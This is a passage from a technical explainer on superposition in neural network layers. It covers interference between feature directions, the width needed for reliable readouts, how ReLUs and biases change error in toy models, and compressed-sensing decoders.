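All four terms are small when i and j differ, because a\* and b\* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. When i = j, the first term is 1 and the other three are small, so the readout picks out the right feature. But if λ = 3, the cosine similarity between any two representation vectors is about 0.9, while that between each feature's probe and its own representation vector is only about 0.1.

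In the proof, the shared components can multiply the unwanted overlaps by up to (1 + λ)², or 16 in this case. Compensating for that takes 256 times the width. A real layer doesn't need this extra width if a\* and b\* each have a dimension to themselves, because the last three terms then vanish and the construction adds just two dimensions. Adding them to the 65,536-dimensional design gives a layer in which a million representation vectors are nearly parallel and one-step readout still works for any hundred active features.

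Those representation vectors have coherence μ = 0.9, so the kμ condition with a permitted error of 0.5 fails even for one active feature. That condition assumes that the network reads each feature with its own representation vector, but the network can read with different vectors. Garg and colleagues make a related point about sparse autoencoders, where a latent's encoder and decoder weights often point in different directions. Researchers have disagreed about which set gives the "true" feature vectors, but a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading.

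Limits on vector length rule out some of these arrangements. Garg and colleagues show that if every representation vector and probe has length at most 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, two representation vectors can't have a cosine similarity above about 0.55. If lengths up to 1.5 are allowed, their bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The vectors in the example with λ = 3 are longer still, at about 3.2. For a trained model, measuring the overlaps between probes and representation vectors would be more direct.

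## How much interference does a typical input cause?

The worst-case calculation assumes that every overlap pushes a readout the same way. With random directions this almost never happens. The overlap between two random sign vectors has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. If k other features are active with value 1, the interference on a feature is a sum of k such overlaps. For a given feature these overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the standard deviation of the interference is

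√(k/d).

The sum behaves like a random walk. After k steps of length 1/√d, each forwards or backwards at random, a walker is usually about √k steps from the start, not k.

In the running example, with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 10/64, or 0.156. We could only conclude from the coherence of the same directions that the interference was between 0 and 11.6. A sum of many small independent terms closely follows a normal distribution, so we can calculate how often the interference crosses the threshold of 0.5, which is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. An inactive feature crosses it with a probability of about 0.0007. Since 999,900 features are inactive, the average input produces about 690 false detections alongside the 100 true ones. An active feature is about equally unlikely to fall below the threshold, but there are only 100 of them,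 so most inputs produce no misses.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of interference | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.22 | 11,800 | 1.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 8,192 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| 16,384 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | almost none |

Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 reduces the standard deviation by less than a third but cuts false detections from 690 to 3, because the tail of a normal distribution falls steeply. A threshold above 0.5 would also reduce false detections but cause more misses.

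Better directions can't lower typical interference by much. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p. The mean squared interference on a feature is at least p(1 − p) times the sum of its squared overlaps with all the others. By the rank argument behind the Welch bound, this sum averages at least (m − d)/d across features. In the running example, the root mean square interference is therefore at least 99.8 percent of √(k/d) for any choice of directions. The same minimum applies to separate probes if each is scaled to read 1 when its feature is active alone. Kerdock directions need far less width than random ones for a worst-case guarantee, but their typical interference is no smaller.

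### The width needed to avoid all errors

An average of three false detections may be acceptable, but to compare this case with the worst-case results we need the width at which no readout fails. For a given active set, Vompa proves that all m readouts have errors below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This is the noise-free case of his result. It assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly distributed over the unit sphere. The feature values may be anything between −1 and 1, provided they don't depend on the directions. The proof has three steps:

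1. Fix the active set, the feature values and one direction aᵢ. For any other direction aⱼ, the average of exp(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) is at most exp(λ²/2d), as it would be for a normal variable with variance 1/d.
2. Since the other directions are independent, multiply these bounds together for all the active features. Markov's inequality turns the product into a limit on large interference. With the best choice of λ, the interference reaches ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k).
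3. Add up this probability for all m features, set the total to δ and solve for d.

The worst-case width for random directions grows roughly as k² because it has to be large enough for every possible active set. Vompa considers one active set at a time, so the width grows as k log m.

For a million features with 100 active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. Random sign vectors needed 830,000 dimensions to cover every active set. When active values may be −1 or 1, any set of directions needs 38,000 dimensions for a worst-case guarantee, which is also more than the formula gives.

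The advantage disappears at smaller widths. In 4,096 dimensions, Vompa's formula allows 26 active features with a 1 percent chance of failure, while Kerdock directions work for every combination of 31. In 65,536 dimensions, the limits are 428 and 127. The typical-case limit is roughly proportional to d and the worst-case limit to √d, but the typical-case limit is also divided by a logarithm of about 19.

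Vompa bounds false detections of inactive features, which receive interference from k others, separately from misses of active ones, which receive it from k − 1. The total probability of failure is at most

2(m − k) exp(−dε²/2k) + 2k exp(−dε²/2(k − 1)).

In the running example, the first term makes up more than 99.99 percent of the total because inactive features far outnumber active ones.

When active features have different values, the interference has variance Σzⱼ²/d, so strong features contribute most of it. Suppose ten of the hundred active features have value 1 and the other ninety have value 0.2. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation falls to 0.058, and a threshold of 0.5 separates out the ten strong features almost perfectly. But detecting the weak features with a threshold of 0.1, half their value, would produce about 41,000 false detections. This matters for language models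 because Vompa found that their activation strengths fall off steeply.

His full theorem also allows for random noise in the activation vector by reserving part of the permitted error for it. Reserving half would quadruple the width to about 61,000, which is more cautious than necessary because independent noise and interference rarely reach their limits together. Vompa also considers RMSNorm, which many transformers use to rescale the activation vector to a fixed length. RMSNorm multiplies a feature's own contribution and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't make the feature easier to read.

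To test the theory, Vompa simulated layers with 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features, all with value 1. He ran 40,000 trials for each combination and compared the failure rate with an estimate from the normal distribution. The estimate got closer to the simulated rate as failures became rarer. He left out combinations with fewer than 100 failures, so the comparison only covers failure rates of 0.25 percent or more. For the running example, the normal distribution implies a width of about 13,100, so the proven figure of 15,300 is not much larger than necessary. The simulations confirm the arithmetic for random directions, but they don't test whether trained networks have such directions.

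Researchers had already found this scaling in hyperdimensional computing, which represents each item by a long random vector and a set by the sum of its items' vectors. A one-step readout checks whether an item is in the set by taking the inner product of the item's vector with the sum and applying a threshold. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, distinguish a guarantee for every set, where the width grows as k², from a guarantee for any one set chosen in advance, where it grows as k log m. For random sign vectors and a threshold of half, their bound on the probability of a false detection is 2m exp(−d/8k). This is Vompa's formula with ε = 0.5 and gives the same 15,300 dimensions. Vompa's version also covers unequal feature values, noise and errors on active features.

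Thomas and colleagues also describe the Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing sets, as a relative of this method that uses sparse binary vectors. The filter needs a width of order k log(1/δ) to keep the probability of a false positive below δ for any one item, however many items exist. Similarly, the false-detection rate of 0.0007 above depends on k, d and the threshold but not on m. The number of features matters only when we count errors across all of them or require that there be none.

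### Typical and largest overlaps

Worst-case and typical-case formulas are easy to confuse. One tempting shortcut takes the distortion that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma permits, √(8 ln m/d), as the typical overlap between two directions. It then multiplies this by √k, as for a random walk, and requires the result to be below 1. This gives a limit of

k < d/(8 ln m),

which is 37 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

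The shortcut mistakenly treats an upper bound on every pair's overlap as the size of a typical overlap. In this example, √(8 ln m/d) is 0.164, while the root mean square overlap is 1/√d, or 0.0156. The random-walk calculation should use the second figure, so the formula for typical interference contains no logarithm. With 100 features in 100 dimensions, the shortcut allows only 2.7 to be active at once, although all 100 could be if their directions were orthogonal.

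The shortcut's limit nevertheless resembles Vompa's, which is k ≤ d/(8 ln(2m/δ)) for ε = 0.5. The logarithm in his formula comes from requiring all m readouts to succeed at once. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the largest interference on any inactive feature is usually about 0.76 even on an ordinary input, nearly five times the standard deviation.

### One fixed set of directions

The 1 percent chance of failure in Vompa's theorem covers the choice of both directions and feature values. The theorem starts with an active set and then draws the directions at random, but a trained network uses the same set of directions for every input.

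An averaging argument closes part of this gap. If a random direction set fails on any given active set with probability at most δ, then random direction sets fail on at most a fraction δ of active sets on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction √δ of direction sets fail on more than a fraction √δ of active sets. With δ = 0.01, at least 90 percent of random direction sets work for at least 90 percent of active sets. Raising both figures to 99 percent requires δ = 0.0001, which increases the width from 15,300 to about 19,000.

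Nearly all randomly chosen sets of directions therefore work for nearly all inputs. But the directions a network learns aren't chosen at random, so we also need conditions that apply to a particular set.

The simplest such result, from Schnass and Vandergheynst's *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, treats only the signs of the active values as random, with positive and negative equally likely. It allows any fixed directions and any active set. The paper's motivating example has 100 active components in 4,096 dimensions, more than the worst-case limit of about √d, or 64.

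For features with values of ±1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sharper version of their bound. The probability that any readout fails at a threshold of half is at most

2m exp(−1/(8kμ²)).

If μ is 1/√d, this is the same formula as for random directions. Kerdock directions have this coherence, and a 16,384-dimensional layer has room for more than a million of them. With these directions, for every set of 100 active features, at least 99.7 percent of the possible sign patterns give correct readouts.

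Schnass and Vandergheynst tested one-step readout in 256 to 4,096 dimensions, using the coordinate axes and a basis of cosine waves as directions. For each combination of dimensions and active features, they generated 1,000 signals with random active sets and signs. The number of features they could recover grew with d/log d, as predicted, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the constant in their theorem guarantees recovery of only 3 active features, while the constant that roughly matched their simulations allows about 136.

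Random signs are a poor model of features that are simply present or absent. If every active value is 1, interference can cancel only when the overlaps have different signs, and low coherence doesn't ensure that. The earlier set of 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, which combines the coordinate axes with a Hadamard matrix, has a coherence of only 1/64. But one column of the standard Hadamard matrix has entries that are all +1/64, so this direction has a positive overlap with every axis. If 100 of the 8,192 features are active at random, about 50 of them are axes, and together they add about 0.78 to the readout of that column's feature. When that feature is inactive, a threshold of 0.5 would falsely detect it on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. Reversing a random half of the axes leaves every overlap the same size but makes most of this interference cancel.

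Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009), in *Model Selection*, give a condition that excludes such cases. They assume that every active set of size k is equally likely and make no assumption about signs. Besides the coherence μ, they measure the average coherence ν. To calculate it, take each feature's average overlap with all the others, ignore the sign, and keep the largest result. One-step readout finds exactly the active features on nearly all inputs if

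- μ ≤ 1/√(10 ln m),
- ν ≤ 12μ/√d,
- k ≤ d/(2 ln m), and
- the smallest active value is large enough compared with the interference and noise.

In the Hadamard example, ν is 0.0078, which exceeds the second condition's limit of 0.0029. The conditions are easy to check for a known set of directions, but the constants are again very large. For 100 equal values and a coherence of 1/√d, the last condition would require about 25 million dimensions, 25 times the number of features in the running example. The theorem therefore describes the kind of geometry that one-step readout requires, but it isn't useful for estimating capacity.

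A nonzero average overlap causes interference that grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, while overlaps of mixed sign cause interference that grows in proportion to √k. If a feature's average overlap with the others is only 0.005, less than a third of the typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions, then 100 active features shift its readout by 0.5. A bias can subtract this shift if it is the same on every input, but not if it varies with the number or strength of active features.

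Other results with random active sets concern whether the active directions can be separated from one another, which iterative decoders need. Tropp's *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* shows that most sets of k directions behave almost as if they were orthogonal when kμ² log k and k‖A‖²/m are both small. The restricted isometry property requires this behavior of every set. Here ‖A‖, the spectral norm of the matrix of directions, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector of feature values. Its square is at least m/d, with equality when the directions spread evenly through the space. Under ideal conditions, k can be of order d/log d.

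Both conditions are necessary in some form. Tropp gives the example of two copies of the same orthogonal basis, where the directions spread evenly but each has a duplicate with an overlap of 1. In 4,096 dimensions, about 45 percent of random sets of 100 directions would contain at least one duplicate pair, which no decoder can tell apart. The second condition detects directions that share a component. If the average overlap across all pairs is 0.005, then k‖A‖²/m is at least 0.5 when k is 100.

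Tropp notes that his theorem improves on the worst-case bound only when d is quite large. If the coherence is 1/√d, then with his constant of about 12, the theorem gives no information about 100 active features until the layer has around 66,000 dimensions. At the same coherence, a simple worst-case argument proves that every set of 100 directions is linearly independent once the layer has about 9,800 dimensions.

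Candès and Plan (2008, *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*) use Tropp's work to analyse the lasso, a relative of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. They assume that the active sets and signs are random, that μ is at most a constant divided by log m, and that k is at most a constant times m/(‖A‖² log m). For evenly spread directions, the limit on k is of order d/log m. If the active values are also large enough compared with the noise, the lasso finds exactly the active features with high probability.

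Candès and Plan's guarantee can't cover every input. They construct a signal in 256 dimensions from 24 directions in a low-coherence set of 511, and the lasso selects 256 directions instead of 24. Such exceptions are rare among random inputs, but a network's actual inputs could include them.

The limit on the largest overlap can be looser if most overlaps are small. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) replaces Tropp's condition on kμ² with one on kμ⁴ and adds a condition on the mean squared overlap. A few pairs of directions can then be fairly close together. This suits trained networks better than a rule that depends only on the closest pair, since related features may well have similar directions.

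The following table shows what each guarantee leaves to chance.

| Source | Directions | Active set | Signs of active values | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vompa | Random | Any one set | Any | One-step |
| Thomas and colleagues | Random | Any one set | All positive | One-step |
| Schnass and Vandergheynst | Fixed | Any | Random | One-step |
| Bajwa and colleagues | Fixed | Random | Any | One-step |
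| Candès and Plan | Fixed | Random | Random | Lasso |

In the results with random active sets, every set of k features is equally likely, but in ordinary text some features are far more common than others and many occur together.

### Fixed k and fixed p

If the number of active features stays the same as a layer grows, the typical-case bound still gives exponential capacity. Solving Vompa's formula for m gives

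m = (δ/2) exp(dε²/2k).

But a feature that is never active is of no use to the network, and every feature that is sometimes active adds to the interference. If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pm and rises with the number of features. Substituting pm for k gives

m = dε² / (2p ln(2m/δ)).

The right side also contains m, but only inside a logarithm, so it changes slowly as m grows. The number of features is therefore roughly proportional to d/p.

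If we double the width of the running example from 15,300 dimensions to 30,600 and keep 100 features active regardless of how many the layer stores, the bound allows about 200 trillion features. If each feature is instead active on one input in 10,000, the bound allows 1.93 million features, of which 193 are active on average. At the same activation rate, it allows about 287,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

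The logarithm is there only because the formula requires every readout to succeed. At fixed p, the variance of the interference is pm/d, so doubling both m and d leaves each readout as reliable as before. The numbers of true and false detections both double. If a network can tolerate a constant error rate per feature, its capacity at fixed p is proportional to its width.

Fixing p also makes the number of active features vary from input to input. If features were independent, this number would have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in the running example. Inputs with more active features than average fail much more often, so at 15,300 dimensions the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

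Real layers may fall between these two cases, because a larger model might add features that are rarer than the ones it already has. The width needed for a second million features in the running example depends heavily on how common they are:

- If they leave the number of active features at 100, they require about 550 more dimensions.
- If each is a tenth as common as the original features, k rises to 110 and they require about 2,100.
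- If they are just as common, k rises to 200 and they require about 16,400, which more than doubles the width.

In the 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues, p is set independently of the number of features or dimensions. The fixed-p calculation therefore applies, and predicts that doubling the width roughly doubles the number of features the model can store at a given level of interference. Their smallest example varies p while keeping the width at two dimensions, with five features of unequal importance. The model stores only the two most important features when all five are dense, four when each is active on 20 percent of inputs, and all five when each is active on 10 percent.

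*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network but measures sparsity by the average number of active features. Adding features while holding that number constant makes each feature rarer, whereas adding them while holding p constant makes more features active at once. Capacity could therefore grow almost exponentially in one experiment and almost linearly in another, even if both keep "sparsity" fixed.

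## What does a ReLU add to the readout?

The calculations so far count a readout as correct if it falls on the right side of a threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on squared error, which also counts errors too small to cross a threshold. Under this measure, a linear readout gains nothing from superposition when the features are uncorrelated.

### Linear readouts

Suppose the m feature values are uncorrelated and each has variance σ². A linear readout returns Cz plus a constant, where z is the list of feature values and C = BᵀA contains the overlaps between probes and representation vectors. If the constant makes each feature's average readout equal its average value, the expected squared error, summed over all features, is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of C − I, where I is the identity matrix.

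Since C has rank at most d, it maps at least m − d directions in the space of feature values to zero, and we can choose these directions at right angles to one another. Along each of them, C − I only reverses the sign, which adds 1 to the sum of squares. The total error is therefore at least

σ²(m − d).

A layer without superposition can do equally well by giving d features their own dimensions and always reading each of the other m − d features as its average value.

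Shi and colleagues compare this minimum with the error of a readout that uses unit representation vectors as probes. The entries of C − I are then the overlaps between different features, and by the rank argument behind the Welch bound the error is at least σ²m(m − d)/d, which is m/d times the minimum. For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, the error is 7.5σ², while the best separate probes achieve 3σ². Reading every feature as its average would give an error of only 5σ².

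When the directions spread evenly through the space, as in the pentagon, the best separate probes are the representation vectors multiplied by d/m. They improve on unit probes only by scaling the readout down. In the running example, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the best probes would give a readout of about 0.004 for an active feature instead of 1. The squared error per input would be 99.6, compared with 100 for a readout of zero for every feature and about 24,400 for unit probes.

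But applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same unit probes detects nearly all the active features, with 690 false detections among a million. The error of 24,400 is almost entirely small interference, typically 0.16, on inactive features, and a nonlinear function can remove most of it.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues store them in one dimension, the first along +1 and the second along −1, so h = z₁ − z₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

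| Active features | h | Readout of first | Readout of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature then has an error of 1, so its mean squared error is p². Its variance is p(1 − p), and the share of that variance that the readout explains is

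1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 89 percent, and at p = 0.01 it is 99 percent.

A linear readout can explain at most half the variance of z₁. The share that the best linear readout explains is the squared correlation between z₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is ½ for every p. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the second feature still accounts for half the variance of h. The total error of the best linear readout is p(1 − p), which equals the σ²(m − d) of the general bound.

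The ReLU readout is better only when p is below 1/3. Above that, both features are active together so often that storing one feature exactly and using the average value for the other works better.

Researchers often test whether a model represents a property by fitting a linear probe to its activations. In this example, the best linear probe would explain only half the variance of a feature that a single ReLU neuron can read almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not necessarily mean the feature is absent.

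### The loss by number of active features

The three directions at 120 degrees work similarly. If only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the negative readouts of the other two to zero, so all three values are exactly right, however strong the active feature is.

Elhage and colleagues explain why their toy model favours such arrangements by splitting its loss according to how many features are active. With independent features, the expected loss is

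L = (1 − p)ᵐ L₀ + p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ L₁ + … + pᵐ Lₘ,

where Lₖ adds up the loss over all sets of k active features. When p is small enough, the first two terms dominate. L₀ is the loss on an empty input and penalises only positive biases. If βᵢ is the bias for feature i, and the active feature has value 1, the next term is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + βᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ + βⱼ)².

The first sum measures the error in reading the active feature, and the second measures interference on all the others. In the corresponding formula for a linear model, each overlap ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩ is squared, so a negative overlap adds as much error as a positive one of the same size. With a ReLU and no bias, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU replaces the negative readout with zero, which is the correct value.

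Negative overlaps alone don't allow much superposition. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and d pairs of opposite directions reach that limit. If the toy model stores more than two features per dimension, some overlaps must be positive. This fits the results of Elhage and colleagues. As they made the features sparser, their trained models first arranged them in opposite pairs and only later showed positive interference and negative biases.

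A negative bias removes positive interference if it is at least as large as the interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so subtracting 0.31 from every readout clears the interference from any single active feature with a value up to 1. But it also lowers the active feature's own readout from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the representation vectors can compensate. The readout of a feature with value z then becomes

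1.45 × ReLU(z − 0.31).

This is correct for z = 1, but a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads as 0. If one feature is active and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, the bias halves the mean squared error from 0.064 to 0.032. The remaining error is on the active feature, whereas without the bias all of it would be on the two inactive neighbours.

When several features are active, their interference adds up and also affects the active features' own readouts. Elhage and colleagues do not write out the terms for these cases. They point out that trained toy models often divide features into small groups, with no overlap between groups. Only a few features can then interfere with any given one, which makes L₁ more important relative to the later terms.

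How far this analysis applies depends on the average number of active features, mp. With five features that are each active on 5 percent of inputs, 20 percent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2 percent have more. In the running example, where the average is 100, the probability that exactly one feature is active is below 1 in 10⁴¹. If every feature in that example overlaps with every other, it makes no practical difference that the ReLU removes negative interference on single-feature inputs.

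A ReLU with a bias still helps in that case, because it removes most of the small interference on inactive features. In the running example, where the interference has a standard deviation of 0.156, a good ReLU readout subtracts 0.56 from the inner product, sets negative results to zero and doubles the rest.

| Readout in 4,096 dimensions, 100 of a million features active | Total squared error per input |
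|---|---|
| Unit representation vectors as probes | 24,400 |
| Every feature read as absent | 100 |
| Best linear readout | 99.6 |
| ReLU with bias | 13 |
| Threshold at 0.72, returning 0 or 1 | 6 |

About 11 of the ReLU's error of 13 comes from the 100 active features, and only 2 from all the inactive ones. The threshold does better because it returns exactly 1 for a feature it detects, which is possible only when the active value is known in advance.

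### Large toy models

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) solved the toy model for a large number of features that are all equally common and important. In their version, the probes can differ from the representation vectors. Feature values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

They trained models with up to 8,192 features and examined C, the matrix of overlaps between probes and representation vectors. As the models grew, the diagonal entries of C became nearly equal to one another, and so did the biases. In one model with 512 features, each active on 4.5 percent of inputs, the diagonal entries were 1.29 and the biases −0.18, both to within about 0.01. Without interference, a feature with value z would read as 1.29z − 0.18, or as zero if that result is negative. A value of 1 would read as 1.11, a value of 0.5 as 0.47, and any value below 0.14 as zero.

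The entries off the diagonal looked like noise. No small group of them dominated any row, so the interference on each feature approached a normal distribution. The readout of a feature with value x is then

ReLU(g(x + ν) + β),

where g is the common diagonal entry, β is the common bias and ν is normally distributed interference. The loss depends only on g, β and the standard deviation of ν. Training can choose the first two freely. For the third, Cowsik and colleagues prove a minimum with an argument close to that of the Welch bound: the variance of ν is at least the variance of one feature times (m/d − 1).

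To check that trained models reach this optimum, they built a set of weights by hand. They took d random columns from an m × m Hadamard matrix, the kind of orthogonal sign matrix used earlier, and multiplied the result by its transpose. After scaling, this gives the minimum interference. A picture of the matrix shows an intricate repeating pattern, which gave the paper its title, whereas trained weights look random. With g and β optimised, the hand-built and trained models had almost the same loss, so the arrangement of directions evidently made no difference once the interference had the right variance and was approximately normal.

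This solution also shows how the loss depends on width. If d is much smaller than mp, the average number of active features, interference drowns the signal and the model does hardly better than reading every feature as absent. If d is much larger than mp, and the features are sparse, the loss per feature is of order p²m/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Summed over all m features and with k = mp, this is

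k²/d.

Each of the k active features has a squared error of order k/d, which is the variance of the interference. Inactive features add at most a logarithmic factor, because the bias suppresses most of their interference.

Cowsik and colleagues also ask whether a better activation function could reduce this error. A function applied to one readout at a time receives only x + ν and can't separate the two. Even if the active features were known, the function would have to estimate each value from a noisy reading, with a squared error of order k/d. The same limit applies to functions that keep only the largest readouts, such as those used in some sparse autoencoders. According to the abstract, changing the activation function in any of these ways can improve the loss by at most a constant factor, though the paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p), or about 9 in the running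 example.

That conclusion depends on feature values varying continuously. When every active feature has value 1, a threshold can be far better than a ReLU. In 16,384 dimensions, the error in the running example would be about 1.3 with the best ReLU readout and 0.0001 with a threshold. Cowsik and colleagues' result therefore concerns how precisely a layer can recover a feature's strength. Most of the remaining error in their model is error in that strength, and detecting which features are present is easier.

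### Other activation functions and data

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) bound the benefit of nonlinearity for a different family of functions. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, omit the bias, and assume that feature values are equally likely to be positive or negative. They measure how far the total squared error falls below that of always returning zero. This reduction is of order pd for a linear readout, or for any layer without overlapping directions, but with a power q it can reach order pd^q when features are rare enough.

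The proof extends the rank argument. The q-th power of an inner product in d dimensions equals an inner product between two vectors of length d^q, each containing all the products of q entries from one of the original vectors. The nonlinear readout therefore acts like a linear one in d^q dimensions. Alon's proof, described earlier, relies on a similar effect when it raises the entries of a matrix to a power.

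The full gain requires more than d^q features and an activation probability of at most about 1/d^q. For the cubic function and 4,096 dimensions, that means at least 69 billion features, each active on fewer than one input in 69 billion. The running example is far outside this range. When features are more common, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also show that, for a class of feature values that includes the normal distribution, the gain can't exceed order d at any sparsity. The proof doesn't depend on the activation function. Each active feature that a readout recovers adds roughly its squared value to the gain, so a layer can return at most order d values at once.

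Linear readouts also fail to exploit sparsity in one setting where the layer itself is nonlinear. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) study layers that keep only the sign of each of their d activations. Each of the m features is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise normally distributed, scaled to have variance 1. They prove that gradient descent with a linear decoder leaves an error of 1 − 2d/(πm) per feature for every p, the same as for features that are always active. Adding a suitable nonlinear function after the linear decoder provably reduces the error, and a decoder with several layers reduces it further.

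### Why worst-case widths hardly change

These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem of Garg and colleagues, which covers a different set of inputs and a different kind of error. Under that theorem, adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not change the order of the required width.

In the two-feature example with p = 0.01, both features are active on one input in 10,000. The ReLU readout fails on those inputs, but they are so rare that the readout still explains 99 percent of each feature's variance. No activation function can guarantee a correct readout for every combination of two active features, because the input with both features active produces the same h as the empty input.

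Detection depends only on how the readouts rank, and applying an increasing function can't improve that ranking. Squared error also depends on the size of each readout, so in the running example a ReLU can shrink a million small errors without making any active feature easier to distinguish from an inactive one.

Removing small errors is still useful if later layers add up many readouts, since interference that is harmless to one neuron could accumulate. Nonlinearity determines whether a network can store more features under squared error, as long as the features are uncorrelated. But it reduces the width required to detect every possible set of active features by at most a constant or logarithmic factor, compared with the k² log m that is enough for linear readouts.

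### Superposition without a ReLU

The bound of σ²(m − d) no longer applies when features are correlated. For example, if two features always have the same value, one dimension can store both and a linear readout can return both exactly. More generally, a linear readout can be exact whenever the feature values vary within a d-dimensional subspace, however many features there are. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this linear superposition. They reserve the term non-linear superposition for features that a non-linear decoder can recover to a given accuracy but no linear decoder can.

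In their smallest experiment, they trained models with and without a ReLU, at different widths, on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model mainly exploited the correlations. It arranged the features in a circle, as the linear model did, so that correlated features supported one another's readouts. With six to ten dimensions, it instead placed the features in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove negative interference.

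Changing the loss can also make a ReLU unnecessary. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein challenge the common assumptions that the number of nearly orthogonal directions limits the number of features and that superposition requires a nonlinear function on each output. They trained a model without a ReLU to store 100 features in two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and usually some others with values up to 0.1. The loss included only the error on the target, so the model's outputs for the other 99 features did not affect it.

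Roe and Goldstein tested the model by activating one feature at a time and checking whether its output was the largest. It was for 31 of the 100 features, and for more than 50 when they trained without any non-target features. By comparison, a plane has room for only three directions if no two may overlap by more than 0.5. Roe and Goldstein spent about 30 hours on the project and say they are not confident in the findings.

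Commenters objected that the modified loss makes the task much too easy, because a model can store a feature without a penalty if it doesn't matter how many others appear active at the same time. One commenter reported that researchers at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had tried nearly the same loss and found it unrealistically easy. Roe and Goldstein accept that choosing the target, or the largest output, acts as a hidden nonlinearity. Their model therefore doesn't contradict the linear bound, which applies when errors on every feature are counted.

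The packing count isn't always an upper limit. If all representation vectors have the same length and only one feature is active, that feature always has the largest inner product, however close its neighbours are. With 100 directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.998. The trained model missed many features because its vectors had unequal lengths. At this spacing, a neighbour that is 0.2 percent longer produces the larger output.

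A ReLU could reconstruct all 100 features exactly, with the ordinary loss, if only one feature were active at a time and its value were always 1. It would subtract 0.998 from each inner product and multiply the result by 507. But an active feature with value 0.99 would then read as zero, and if two neighbouring features were active together, each would read as 507 instead of 1.

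## Can a decoder that works in several steps recover more features?

A decoder that estimates all the features jointly can remove interference that would distort a one-step readout. The theory of such decoders is called compressed sensing, and it is used to produce a medical image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. In a network layer, the d activations are the measurements and the m feature values are the unknowns.

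### Recovering a sparse list from few numbers

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of feature values z satisfy h = Az, where the columns of A are the representation vectors, but requiring z to be sparse can leave only one. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k nonzero values, gave the same h. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values, and A would map it to zero. This can't happen if every set of 2k representation vectors is linearly independent, which is almost certain for random directions once d is at least 2k. In the running example, 200 dimensions would be enough to determine which 100 of the million features are active. But finding them by trial could mean checking 10⁴⁴² sets, and a tiny error in h could make the wrong set fit.

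Basis pursuit avoids the search by choosing the list with the smallest total absolute value. Efficient algorithms can find this list, and it tends to be sparse. For example, take three unit vectors in a plane, pointing east, north and north-east, and let h = (1, 1). We can produce h from east and north with values of 1 each, for a total of 2, or from north-east alone with a value of 1.41. Basis pursuit chooses north-east. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, which makes all three features active.

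The restricted isometry property ensures that this choice is the right one. It requires a constant δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every list z with at most s nonzero values. If this holds for s = 2k, two different k-sparse lists can't produce the same h, because their difference keeps most of its length. Vompa cites a stronger result by Emmanuel Candès, which says that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse list exactly if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If h contains noise, the error in the recovered values is at most proportional to it.

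Random directions have this property once d is of order k ln(m/k). For one fixed set of 2k directions, the probability that some combination changes length too much falls as exp(−cd), where the constant c depends on δ. There are roughly exp(2k ln(m/k)) such sets, so a width d proportional to k ln(m/k) makes the sum of their failure probabilities small.

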